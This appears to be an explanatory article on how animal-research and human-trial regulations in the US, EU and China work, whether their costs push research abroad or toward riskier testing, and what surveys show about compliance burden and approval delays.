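# Does research regulation raise costs and push biotechnology toward riskier testing?

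## What rules must biomedical research pass before and during human testing?

Biomedical research regulation consists of the laws, funding conditions and review procedures that govern experiments on animals and people. Before a patient can receive a new drug or implant, its developer usually has to satisfy animal-welfare rules in the laboratory and then a separate set of rules for human trials. Both sets work mainly by requiring official permission, called authorisation, before a project, laboratory or trial can start.

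Critics argue that these permissions cost so much that some researchers abandon projects, move them abroad or take a less careful route to human testing. Defenders answer that the rules prevent suffering and injury, and that other causes explain much of the shift. The dispute depends partly on which steps the law requires and which are only habit, because a company can drop a habit without breaking the law.

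A hypothetical American company is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that reads or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. A surgeon would implant the device, a small array of electrodes, in the brain of a paralysed person, who could then move a cursor by trying to move a hand. The company has private investors and no government grant, which affects the rules it must follow. Its engineers can test the electrodes in salt water and on cultured cells without asking any animal-welfare or medical regulator, but that changes when they want to put the device into a living animal.

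### Animal experiments in the United States

The main American statute is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which the Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces. Congress passed it amid anger over stolen pets and animals kept in "cramped, uncomfortable, and unsanitary" quarters, according to a passage quoted in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The Animal Welfare Act*. Research facilities covered by the Act must register with the USDA and accept unannounced inspections. About 1,100 had registered at the time of the workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Evolving Regulatory Environment* (2012).

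The Act leaves out most of the animals that laboratories use. It first covered six kinds of animal, and in 1970 Congress extended it to warm-blooded animals in general. The USDA's inspection service immediately interpreted this as excluding birds, rats and mice, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. In 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the statute. The current definition of "animal", published by govinfo, the US government's document service, omits birds, rats and mice "bred for use in research".

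So the company may put its electrodes into laboratory rats without federal animal-welfare permission. But a rat's brain is a poor model of a person's, and the surgeons will want to practise on pigs and then on macaques. The Act covers both species, because it excludes farm animals only when they are kept for purposes such as food, fibre or agricultural research.

To experiment on the pigs and macaques, the company needs approval from an animal ethics committee, which in the United States is called an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee. The federal regulation *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, published online in the government's eCFR, requires the company's chief executive to appoint a chair and at least two other members. The committee must include a veterinarian with experience of laboratory animals and one person who has no other tie to the company.

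The researchers submit a written proposal that gives the species, the approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them and everything that will happen to them. To approve it, the committee must find that the procedures avoid or minimise pain, that the researchers have looked for alternatives to painful procedures and described their search, and that the work does not needlessly repeat earlier experiments. Animals must have anaesthetics or pain relief unless the lead researcher gives a written justification for withholding them. One qualified member can approve the project if no member requests a full meeting. The committee inspects the facilities every six months, reviews each project afresh at least every three years, and can suspend work that departs from the approved plan.

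The committee may not prescribe research methods or set standards for the design of experiments unless another law allows it. The eCFR conditions for approval do not include weighing the animals' suffering against the value of the results. Congress made such committees compulsory in 1985, after exposés of primate laboratories in Silver Spring, Maryland, and at the University of Pennsylvania shocked the public.

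A federal health grant would add a second set of rules. The Public Health Service (PHS), the group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), attaches its own animal welfare policy to its funding. Under the NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, that policy covers all live vertebrates, including rats and fish. The institution must commit to the policy in a document called an Animal Welfare Assurance, which the NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare must approve. The grant cannot pay for any work on live animals without both an approved Assurance and IACUC approval of the project.

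These conditions also apply to grant-funded work abroad, though not in full. If an American grant holder has its animal work done abroad, its own IACUC remains responsible for the review. A foreign institution that receives the grant directly needs an Assurance but no IACUC approval, and it commits to following local law and international guiding principles. The invented company, which is privately funded, could have its monkeys' surgery done overseas without meeting either condition.

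### The European Union's "no, unless"

If the company had set up in the Netherlands instead, it would have needed permission for its rat experiments too. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010) covers live vertebrates and cephalopods (which include octopuses and squid). It applies to any procedure that may hurt an animal at least as much as the skilled insertion of a needle, regardless of who funds it. Its preamble cites differences between national laws that hindered trade and new knowledge of animals' capacity to suffer.

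| Animal in the experiment | US Animal Welfare Act | PHS policy (funded work only) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | Covered | Covered | Covered, with extra limits |
| Pig, in implant research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rat or mouse bred for research | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fish or frog | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Octopus | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

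Member states must write a directive into their own law. *Research Involving Non-Human Primates* (Bijker, Geluk and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch government, describes the resulting approach as "no, unless". An animal experiment is forbidden unless there are compelling reasons for it, no suitable alternative exists, the institution is licensed and the staff are qualified.

In the Netherlands, the food and product safety authority licenses the institution, and a Central Committee on Animal Experiments licenses the project after taking advice from an animal ethics committee. An animal-welfare body within the institution advises staff and follows the work. It resembles an IACUC but does not license projects. In *Legal opinion on the regulation of animal testing for scientific purposes*, Curran (2025) compared national laws and found that some other member states let such in-house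 bodies authorise projects.

The project evaluation is based on two ideas. One is the three Rs: replacement, reduction and refinement of animal experiments. Replacement means using non-animal methods, often called new approach methodologies (NAMs), wherever they would work. These are tests on human cells, tissue chips or computer models. If EU law recognises such a method for obtaining the result, the animal procedure is prohibited. Reduction means using the fewest animals that will still give a reliable answer, and refinement means causing them the least possible pain and distress. For the implant, a reviewer might press the company to test its materials for toxicity in cell culture, calculate how many pigs it needs, and improve pain relief after surgery.

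The other idea is harm-benefit analysis, in which the authority must decide whether the expected results justify the animals' expected suffering, "taking into account ethical considerations". The directive contains no formula for this decision. Apart from a narrow emergency exception, it bans procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A project authorisation runs for at most five years, and the authority normally has 40 working days to decide on a complete application.

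Primates get further protection. The company would have to show that no other species could serve its purpose, and its applied research would have to address a life-threatening or debilitating condition. The European Union defines a debilitating condition as a reduction in a person's normal physical or psychological ability to function, so paralysis qualifies, but an implant that let healthy people play video games faster would not. Basic research on how the brain controls movement could still use macaques. A safeguard clause lets a member state make a case for primate research outside these limits on medical purpose. Research on great apes is banned except under a similar clause. Authorities must inspect primate users every year and assess what each finished primate project achieved and what harm it did.

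Member states could keep stricter rules that were in force on 9 November 2010, but as Curran notes, they may not add new ones.

### China's licences and guidelines

China's laboratory-animal law has a different origin. *The laboratory animal legal system of China* (Gao, 2020) traces it mainly to the wish for reliable, reproducible results that other countries would accept, with animal welfare added gradually. The 1988 regulations cover animals bred in captivity under microbial control, with a known genetic background or source. A 1997 official document introduced the three Rs. In 2001 the Ministry of Science and Technology created separate licences for producing and using laboratory animals, so the invented company would need a use licence before its first operation in China.

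The ministry's 2006 guidelines call for protecting animals from unnecessary hunger, pain and fear, and they class surgery without anaesthesia as cruelty. Primates should, in principle, be allowed to live out their natural lives after an experiment. At the National Academies workshop, Jianfei Wang, who then directed laboratory animal science for GlaxoSmithKline in China, said the guidelines also required committee review and the use of the three Rs in designing experiments. A 2018 guideline covers humane endpoints, the points at which researchers must stop an experiment to spare the animal. National measures on science ethics that took effect in December 2023 require ethics review of research on people and on laboratory animals, and a second, expert review of clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces.

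Enforcement has lagged behind the written rules. Gao cites a study of Shanxi province in which only one of 11 universities held a licence to use animals, while the others experimented without one. In a national survey published in 2017, however, 84% of 1,563 responses reported an ethics committee for animal welfare. Gao complains that officials concentrate on issuing licences and neglect daily supervision. This account dates from 2020 and may no longer hold.

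### From the laboratory to the first patient

Back in the United States, the company has its results from pigs and macaques. So far, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has not given any permission. A device shipped only for research on laboratory animals is largely exempt from the agency's rules on device trials if it carries a warning label. But the FDA expects any safety study it will later rely on to meet its standards for laboratory records and quality control.

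Before a first-in-human trial, the first test of a drug or device in people, the company must apply for an investigational device exemption (IDE). This exempts an unapproved device from rules that would otherwise keep it off the market, so that doctors can lawfully study it. Under the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), an implant that could seriously harm a participant counts as a "significant risk device", and its sponsor, the company or person behind the trial, needs FDA approval. A brain implant easily meets that definition. A headband that reads brain signals through the scalp might not, in which case the company would need only an ethics committee's approval and would not have to apply to the FDA.

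An application to test a medical device on patients contains the trial plan, an analysis of the risks, a report of all earlier investigations, a description of how the company makes the device and the forms that patients will sign. Under the eCFR's *FDA action on applications*, the FDA may approve the trial, approve it with modifications or disapprove it. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, once the ethics committee has also agreed. Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had caused serious infections in many women.

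Drugs go through a similar process. Iowa State University's *FDA investigational drugs devices* lists separate federal rules for drugs and devices, and common rules on consent and ethics review. The drug's sponsor files an Investigational New Drug application (IND), which describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the results of laboratory and animal studies, and the plan for the trial. The trial may also begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. The modern IND system dates from the early 1960s, when thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

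Drug and brain implant trials also usually differ in their first participants. Many drugs are first given to healthy volunteers in a Phase I trial, which mainly tests safety and dose. Researchers don't open healthy people's skulls to test an electrode, so they test implants in patients from the start, typically in a small feasibility study and then in a larger pivotal one.

Drug and device trials both need approval from a human research ethics committee, called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the board reviews trials of brain implants. It judges whether the likely benefits to the participant or to society outweigh the risks, and whether people will understand what they are agreeing to. Consent can be hard to establish when a candidate can barely communicate, so researchers may ask the same question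 in several ways or rely on yes-or-no answers. The board must also consider the risk of hacking and what happens to the implant when the study ends. It can demand changes or refuse approval, and it reviews the trial at least once a year. Congress put this kind of review into law in 1974, after the Tuskegee study was exposed, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

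Australia handles most early trials through its Clinical Trial Notification scheme. The sponsor notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which does not evaluate the data before the trial begins. A human research ethics committee reviews the trial's science and ethics, and the institution hosting the trial must also agree to it.

During the American trial, the company must report serious unexpected harms and get further approval for significant changes to the plan. The FDA may inspect the trial. If the results are good, the company applies for premarket approval, the permission to sell a high-risk device. A drug maker files a new drug application instead.

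### What the law compels and what is custom

Some of these steps are binding on everyone they cover: IACUC approval for pigs and macaques, the IDE or IND, IRB approval and, with narrow exceptions, the patient's informed consent. The PHS policy binds only institutions that receive PHS funding. Accreditation by AAALAC International, a private body that inspects animal facilities, is voluntary, though many laboratories seek it. Universities add their own requirements. For example, West Virginia University's *SOP 023 Research Involving Investigational Devices and HUDs* requires the FDA to have assigned the trial an IDE number before the IRB gives final approval. The federal rule doesn't require this order, since a sponsor may list IRBs in its IDE application that it has not yet approached.

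Animal testing is the hardest step to classify as required or optional. No rule specifically requires a company to test a device in pigs or macaques before implanting it in a person. But the sponsor must report its earlier laboratory, animal and human testing, and that evidence must be adequate to justify the trial. In 2021 the FDA issued guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation, which includes recommendations for animal studies. The guidance is expressly non-binding. In it, "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a company may propose another approach. The guidance even suggests a small early trial in patients where laboratory and animal methods cannot supply the information needed to finish a design. But the FDA decides whether the evidence is adequate, so a company that skipped animal studies would risk having its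 application rejected.

The rules for drugs are similar. The IND rule requires adequate pharmacology and toxicology data from animal or laboratory studies, but the usual practice of testing a drug in one rodent and one non-rodent species comes from guidelines, which the FDA has begun to relax. Curran likewise finds that animal tests persist in several fields of safety law partly because statutes require them and partly because regulators often accept nothing else. In the EU, tests done to satisfy regulators account for about 17% of all uses of animals in experiments, but 32% of the severe ones.

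## How could a rule meant to protect make testing riskier?

A rule that makes one way of testing safer can still raise the total danger if it pushes enough developers towards a more dangerous way. The argument has five steps:

1. A rule makes a kind of test slower or more expensive.
2. Some projects no longer pay for themselves if they include that test.
3. Their owners absorb the cost, abandon the project, relocate the work to another country or substitute a different test.
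4. Some of the relocated or substituted tests expose participants to more risk than the original would have done.
5. If enough projects take that riskier route, they cause more harm than the rule prevents.

Suppose the implant company learns that permission for its macaque experiments will take an extra year. It might pay its staff with investors' money through the delay and carry on, or it might give up. It might hire a laboratory abroad to operate on the monkeys, which counts as displacement if the rule at home prompted the move. Or it might skip the macaques, rely on pigs and cell cultures, and implant a patient sooner, which is a form of substitution.

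Moving tests abroad or replacing them with other tests isn't dangerous in itself. A foreign laboratory may be just as careful, and a test on human cells may detect a toxic material that monkeys would tolerate. So step 4 needs its own evidence comparing what happens to people under the new testing and the old.

### How many projects have to switch

Step 5 comes down to arithmetic. Let p0 be the risk per project before the rule, p1 the risk per project that complies with it, pf the risk on the alternative route, and s the share of projects that switch to that route. The average risk under the rule is then:

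(1 − s) × p1 + s × pf

If the alternative is more dangerous than complying, this average exceeds the original risk, p0, when:

s > (p0 − p1) / (pf − p1)

The top of the fraction is how much safer the rule makes each project that complies, and the bottom is how much more dangerous the alternative is than complying.

In an invented example with 1,000 projects of equal size, 2 would seriously injure someone before the rule, and only 1 would if all of them complied. On the alternative route, the rate is 5 per 1,000. The threshold at which the rule no longer reduces total injuries is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or one quarter of projects switching. If 250 projects switch, they cause 1.25 injuries on average and the 750 that comply cause 0.75, so the total is back to 2. If 400 switch, the total rises to 2.6. If only 100 switch, it falls to 1.4, but participants in those 100 projects are still worse off,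 because their risk has risen from 2 per 1,000 to 5 per 1,000.

If the alternative carried a risk of 1.5 per 1,000, it would be more dangerous than complying, but no amount of switching could raise the total above 2 per 1,000. At the other extreme, a rule that doesn't make participants safer has a threshold of zero. Some animal-welfare rules could fall into this category. If a committee's review spares pigs pain but leaves the later patient's risk unchanged, any shift towards a more dangerous human trial raises the risk to people. The pigs' welfare would still count in the rule's favour, but the formula doesn't include it.

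If the owners of 200 projects, a fifth of the total, give up, those projects injure no participants, so more of the others can switch to the riskier route before total injuries return to 2. The threshold becomes (2 − 0.8) / (5 − 1), or 30% of the original projects. At that point, 300 projects on the riskier route cause 1.5 injuries and the 500 that comply cause 0.5. But with only 800 projects left, the average risk has risen to 2.5 injuries per 1,000 projects. To keep the average risk to each participant from rising, the threshold would have to be 20% of the original projects.

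Neither measure includes the treatments that those 200 projects might have produced. A rule expensive enough to end all research would eliminate the risk of testing, but paralysed people would never get the implant.

Researchers have made the same calculation for a real proposal in air travel. Parents in the United States may hold a child under two on their laps on flights, and safety advocates have called for a rule requiring a separate child seat. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that such a rule would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year. But many parents would have to buy an extra ticket, and some would drive instead, which is usually more dangerous. The rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5% to 10% of families switched to driving.

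The central estimate was 5.4%. It fell to about 1% if these families had the same risk per mile as the average American motorist, and rose to about 13% if each flight they gave up meant 200 extra miles of driving instead of 300. Newman and colleagues did not count the lives that would be saved if some families stayed at home.

A threshold doesn't show how many families would switch to driving, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to assume a figure. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) put it at about 14% and calculated 72 extra deaths over ten years from a rule meant to save one infant. The agency based the 14% on separate assumptions for each distance, from a third of trips under 500 miles to 5% of the longest trips it counted. It conceded that the effect of air fares on the choice between flying and driving was "not well established". The National Transportation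 Safety Board had earlier rejected the FAA's estimates of switching as too high.

### Cost, movement and risk

People arguing about research regulation often conflate the claims that the rules cost money, that they move research, and that they raise risk, but each can be true without the next.

The implant company may find the rules expensive but stay where it is, because its surgeons, engineers and patients all live nearby and moving would cost more than complying. Or it may send its monkey experiments to a country with quicker approval and an equally skilled laboratory. That might leave the monkeys worse off, but it would not put the first patient in any more danger.

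The later claims don't prove the earlier ones either. Companies also move for lower wages, tax credits or a better supply of monkeys, so the number of departures is weak evidence of how many the rules caused. Risk can also rise without a move, if a company stays and drops an animal study that the law didn't specifically require.

### Pollution havens

Economists have spent decades on a similar argument about factories. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules in rich countries push dirty industries into poorer countries with weaker rules. Taylor recalls in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* that, in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, people used the hypothesis to predict an environmental disaster in Mexico and heavy job losses in its trading partners.

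The evidence for a general effect is weak. An OECD working paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, found that stricter policy had no significant effect on overall trade in manufactured goods, though it did put a country's dirtier industries at a disadvantage. That effect was notably smaller than the effect of removing trade barriers. Karlsson (2025) notes that many recent studies support the hypothesis, but objects that none uses a theoretically consistent version of the gravity model, a standard way of predicting trade between countries.

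Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found a clear case of displacement in battery recycling. In 2009 the United States cut its limit for airborne lead by 90%, while Mexico kept its limit at the old American level. Lead levels near the affected American plants fell by 44% relative to other monitored sites. American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014, and Mexican recycling plants grew much faster than similar industries. Within two miles of those plants, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points from 9.5%, compared with births slightly farther away. The increase was concentrated among mothers in hospitals that mainly serve poorer people.

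This is good evidence that a rule moved a dangerous activity and that people were hurt where it went. It doesn't show that total harm rose, because the main findings of Tanaka and colleagues don't compare the health gains near the American plants with the losses in Mexico.

The record is mixed partly because some industries can move more easily than others. A steel mill is hard to move because it depends on its port, railway and local customers. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns about green regulation pushing industry to pollution havens may be overstated*, conclude that the effect is real under some conditions but far from universal. They found only weak signs of it even in South Asia's trade with rich countries, where one might expect a strong effect. In biomedical research, a toxicity study that a company buys from a contractor is probably easier to move than a university's primate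 centre, so a single answer is unlikely to hold for all research.

### Drivers and seat belts

In the 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman, who also studied drug regulation, argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers responded by taking more risks. He found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and others outside them did, with no fall in total deaths.

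In this example, the same drivers use the same roads, but they drive less carefully, so their cars protect them less than engineers expected. The equivalent in medical research would be a surgeon who checks a trial plan less closely because a committee has already approved it. In the formula, that would make p1 higher than regulators had hoped, even if no project switched.

Later researchers challenged the size of Peltzman's effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protection from safety equipment appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA, the US road safety agency,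 credits its vehicle standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

The dispute isn't quite over. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that studies using crash tests or police accident reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies that cover all drivers in a state find about 10%. They think the smaller figure is more plausible. Crash studies leave out everyone who avoided a crash, and careful people are more likely to wear seat belts. Some belted drivers may also take more risks, but the two kinds of study measure somewhat different things, so we can't be sure that riskier driving explains the whole gap. Even a 10% reduction means that seat belts save lives. Peltzman was probably right that some drivers respond to safety rules by taking more risks, but wrong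 that their response cancels the benefit.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Arguments like these have a long history, and the economist Albert Hirschman thought people used them too often. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he sorted the standard objections to reform into three kinds: that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), that it will change nothing important (futility), and that it will endanger something else of value (jeopardy).

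The claim that a patient-safety rule injures more patients is a perversity argument. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, points out that Peltzman's finding about cars shows futility, because total deaths stayed the same. An animal-welfare law that protected animals but made human trials more dangerous would fall under jeopardy, because it would achieve its own aim while undermining another. Writers on animal research have also used these categories in the dispute over experiments that move abroad.

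Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes happen, but he thought critics claim them far more often than they occur, partly because it is flattering to see through other people's good intentions. He thought side effects usually cancel only part of a reform's benefit. Seat belts might make some drivers careless, but he considered it "quite unlikely" that total deaths would rise. Governments also learn from experience and can correct a rule that backfires.

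Hirschman had examined one claim of a perverse effect himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners, and most local accounts held that it had only led landowners to evict their tenants. When Hirschman checked the record, he found that the law had various useful results. Belief in a perverse effect can also cause harm. English critics argued that poor relief created poverty, and in 1834 Parliament responded by confining help to workhouses, which were made deliberately humiliating to deter people from asking.

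Still, an overused argument can be true in a given case. Hillman (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, thinks lawmakers should at first be suspicious of claims that a law has backfired, since critics make them constantly and seldom prove them. But he adds that a well-supported claim may be the most relevant argument against a law. Sunstein agrees that such claims are sometimes right and wants researchers to test them. Supporters of reform make these claims too. *The rhetoric of reaction extended*, a reply to Sunstein, uses evidence of futility and perversity to argue for more ambitious policies in place of small ones.

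Hirschman's point about governments learning from experience is also less reassuring when research moves abroad. A regulator will hear about an injury in a trial it supervises, but it may never hear about an injury in another country or a treatment that nobody developed.

### The evidence each link needs

To measure a rule's cost, a study has to separate what the rule adds from what a careful developer would spend anyway. The implant company would need a vet and decent housing for its macaques even if no law required them, because sick monkeys give poor data. The rule adds only the cost of the paperwork, the delay and any further changes the committee demands.

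The battery study is a good model for showing that a rule moves research. Only one of the two countries changed its rule, on a known date, and trade records showed where the batteries went. To study experiments in the same way, researchers would need figures from before and after a change in the law, and a field or country it didn't affect for comparison. Timing alone can mislead because, as Saleem and Gozgor note of pollution, governments may tighten rules when an industry is already changing. Interviews can help establish why a company left, though people who dislike a rule have a motive to blame it. Abandoned projects are the hardest to count, since many leave no public record.

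To show that the new route is more dangerous, researchers need injury rates from similar trials on both routes, with similar participants and equally thorough reporting. A country with few recorded injuries may have safe trials or bad records. The projects that switch may also differ from those that stay. If the makers of the most dangerous implants are the most likely to leave, a high injury rate abroad may be due to the implants rather than how they are tested there.

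Whether total risk has risen depends on all of these figures and on how many injuries the rule prevents. In the child-seat dispute, the risks of flying and driving were fairly well known, but the share of families who would switch was not. In medical research, the risks may be harder to estimate than the share that switches, because early trials are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 5 serious injuries per 1,000 participants, researchers would need about 3,000 participants on each route, and an early trial of a brain implant may have ten.

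## What do animal-research rules cost in money and time?

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of how American academics spend their working hours. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covered 13,453 researchers who led federally funded projects at 111 institutions. On average, they estimated that 42% of their time on those projects went to meeting requirements and the rest to the research itself. A 2005 survey produced almost the same result. NIH OLAW, which oversees animal work funded by federal health grants, says that researchers again put the share at almost half in 2018.

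In the 2012 survey, more than half of the lost research time went on writing grant proposals (15.4% of all research time) and progress reports (7.6%). Other administration took 19.3%, and the most common tasks were managing the project's finances, dealing with staff and recording how people divided their hours between grants. Scientists who don't use animals would have most of this work too. FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, attributes the loss of more than 40% of federally funded research time to "uncoordinated, duplicative, or inconsistent" rules, but that figure includes the time spent on proposals and reports.

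A quarter of the researchers had to meet animal-care requirements, and 79% of those said the requirements took at least "some" time away from research. Schneider and colleagues call animal care the most intensive category. Researchers with a substantial animal workload rated each task on a scale from 1 (no time lost) to 5 (very much). Preparing a proposal for the committee scored 3.6, yearly reviews and the rewrites due every three years scored 3.4, and revisions requested by reviewers scored 3.3. Keeping veterinary records, which a careful laboratory would do anyway, scored 2.3.

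Those scores can't be converted into hours, but other answers allow a rough estimate. Researchers who faced only the common tasks of finance, staffing and time records said they lost 40% of their research time. The figure was 43% for those who also faced one specialised group of rules, such as those on animals and laboratory safety or those on human participants, and 46% for those who faced two or more. One specialised group therefore seems to add about three percentage points, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week spent entirely on such projects. The true figure for animal work may be higher, because this average mixes it with less demanding kinds of compliance, but it is still far below 42%.

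Even these numbers may be too high. Only 26% of the people contacted replied, and those who resent paperwork had more reason to reply. The answers are also estimates from memory and exclude private companies. On the other hand, a survey of grant holders leaves out people who gave up animal work because of the rules.

The researchers thought more administrative help could cut the 42% to about 31%, saving them roughly four hours a week. Universities could therefore recover some of the lost time without a change in the law, though they would have to pay the extra staff.

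Estimates in money are rarer. Vanderbilt University calculated that complying with all federal rules cost it about $146 million in 2013, around 11% of its non-hospital spending, but animal research was only one part of that. Prices for single animals are more informative. In *International Animal Research Regulations* (2012), published by the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council, the neurophysiologist Roger Lemon put the price of a purpose-bred macaque in Britain at about £20,000, and its housing and care at £50 to £70 a day. A year of housing and care therefore cost about as much as the macaque itself. If the implant company from the earlier example had bought eight macaques and then waited a year for permission to use them, it would have spent between £146,000 and £204,000 on their care, in addition to its engineers' pay.

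Lemon attributed some of the cost to rising welfare standards and some to security. He thought the expense had one advantage, since nobody could afford to use monkeys for trivial work. But he also thought it threatened serious research, because primate centres would struggle to compete with cheaper kinds of science.

### What the law requires and what universities add

American universities create part of the burden themselves. In 2018, COGR, an association of research universities and medical centres, asked its 188 members whether they had dropped certain requirements that federal law did not impose, and 94 replied. Federal rules then required yearly renewal only for projects that used species covered by the Animal Welfare Act or had Defense Department money, but 53% of respondents still required it for other projects. A third required written evidence that an experiment did not repeat earlier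 work, although the USDA would have accepted a signed assurance. More than half had not adopted the practice of letting researchers give an approximate number of animals, which is all the federal regulation requires.

Administrators gave several reasons for keeping these rules. Some thought a single standard for all projects would prevent mistakes, and others said their software couldn't handle two standards. One didn't know that the USDA allowed the simpler assurance. The survey answer that a form was "not burdensome" came from administrators, who read the form, and the researchers who had to complete it might have disagreed.

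Some of the extra work also protects animals the law does not cover. The USDA requires laboratories to grade experiments by how much pain they cause, but only for species under the Act. About 85% of the universities also graded experiments on other species, and many explained that every animal deserved the same concern. COGR notes that this is optional and suggests a simpler system with two categories. A university that followed the legal minimum would save time, but its committee might look less closely at painful experiments on mice.

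The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) criticises NIH OLAW for issuing more than 150 guidance documents on animal programmes. Universities often treat these documents as binding, although they have no legal force. This caution is understandable, because a university that loses its approved Assurance also loses its grants for animal work.

Other requirements can't change without an act of Congress. In 2016 Congress ordered the responsible agencies to reduce paperwork for animal researchers without weakening the protection of animals. NIH, USDA and FDA concluded in their response, *Reducing Administrative Burden for Researchers* (2019), that they could not relax the six-monthly laboratory inspections because two statutes require them. They promised instead to align their reporting schedules, clarify which activities needed no committee review and allow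 at least 60 days for comments on important new guidance. The USDA also stopped requiring a yearly review of each project, leaving a full review every three years, and stopped making laboratories renew their registration.

These changes helped administrators more than researchers. NIH's *21st Century Cures Act* reports a 2023 survey of 285 people who ran animal ethics committees. Of these, 52% thought the NIH's changes had been very or extremely effective at reducing their own work, but only 25% thought the same about researchers' work, and 40% saw no benefit for researchers. They rated the USDA's changes slightly higher, though 45% still saw no benefit for researchers. Many administrators said they now had more time to help scientists with forms. According to NIH's *Survey Results* (2026), the agency plans to survey the administrators again and look for ways to track the effects on researchers.

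Some promised reforms are also unfinished. In October 2023, the NIH stopped taking comments on a faster way of reviewing projects, but it had not published the final guidance by April 2026.

The National Academies committee offers seven further options for animal research, out of 53 for research regulation as a whole. It doesn't rank them. The most ambitious would put all animal research under one agency. This would end contradictions such as the different minimum cage sizes that the USDA and the NIH rely on. But it would need a new law, and if Congress extended the USDA's authority to rats and mice at the same time, laboratories could end up with more work. A smaller reform would divide the species between the USDA and the NIH and close the Defense Department's review office, which reviews projects again after a university committee has approved them. A third option is closer coordination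 between the existing agencies, though the committee admits that the 2016 law was meant to do this and achieved little.

Under two more options, NIH OLAW would withdraw most of its extra guidance and move its paperwork online. A university's Assurance now usually runs to at least 20 pages, goes back and forth by email and can take months to renew. A sister office that handles research integrity asks for about two pages and can finish within days. NIH OLAW also makes universities renew every four years, although its own policy allows five. Under the last two options, the agencies would pay for, or Congress would require, regular updates of the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the standard American manual, which dates from 2011.

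All of these options would keep committee review. If they can save as much time as their supporters hope, much of the present burden comes from duplication and could be removed without harming the animals. But the committee's evidence for this comes largely from research associations and earlier panels, and the associations have an interest in lighter rules. Some of the remedies are already under way. *New Universal Protocol Template for IACUC Submissions* (Cobb, 2025) describes a standard application form, released in January 2025 after years of discussion, that covers every point the regulations require.

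### Waiting for permission in Europe

European researchers complain mostly about delay. Under EU rules, authorities have 40 working days, or about eight weeks, to decide on an application, and may extend this once, by 15 working days, for complex projects. In 2021 a group of neuroscientists led by Judith Homberg argued in the journal *Neuron* that bureaucracy was delaying and even halting studies. EARA's *European neuroscientists fear research restrictions* (2021) summarises their case. The group said that a first approval should take about six months on average but often took much longer, and that German authorities failed to process 80% of applications in time. As a result, getting permission could take longer than the experiment.

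The researchers' six months and the eight-week legal limit are not directly comparable. The legal limit starts only when the authority has a complete application. Researchers probably count from when they start writing, including time spent consulting their institution's welfare staff and answering questions. If officials return an application because it doesn't justify the number of mice, that delay adds to the researcher's wait, but the eight weeks haven't started.

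The 80% figure needs more caution because it comes from scientists who were campaigning against the delays, and EARA, an association that promotes animal research, signed their article. Germany's official yearly statistics on animal experiments can't be used to check it, since they don't record how long officials took to decide. German researchers may well wait too long, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

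Delay does more damage once an experiment has begun. Suppose the implant company operates on three pigs and finds that the electrodes slip. Its engineers want to try a different anchor on the fourth pig. If this counts as a change to the approved project, they must submit an amendment and wait for an answer. Meanwhile, the company still has to pay the surgical team, and the remaining pigs grow, which matters when a device has to fit a skull. The engineers may finish with the old anchor instead and learn less from the remaining pigs. Next time they may write a vaguer application to give themselves more freedom, which makes the reviewers' job harder.

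Homberg and her colleagues complained that researchers needed express permission even to use fewer animals or take fewer measurements. The EU directive requires a new authorisation only for changes that may make things worse for the animals, so any stricter requirement must come from national law or local practice. Many American universities use a quicker method, in which a committee approves a range of options in advance, such as several anaesthetics, and a veterinarian can then confirm that a proposed change falls within it. In COGR's survey, 77% of universities used this method, and 93% let staff or a veterinarian handle small changes.

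### From cats to mice

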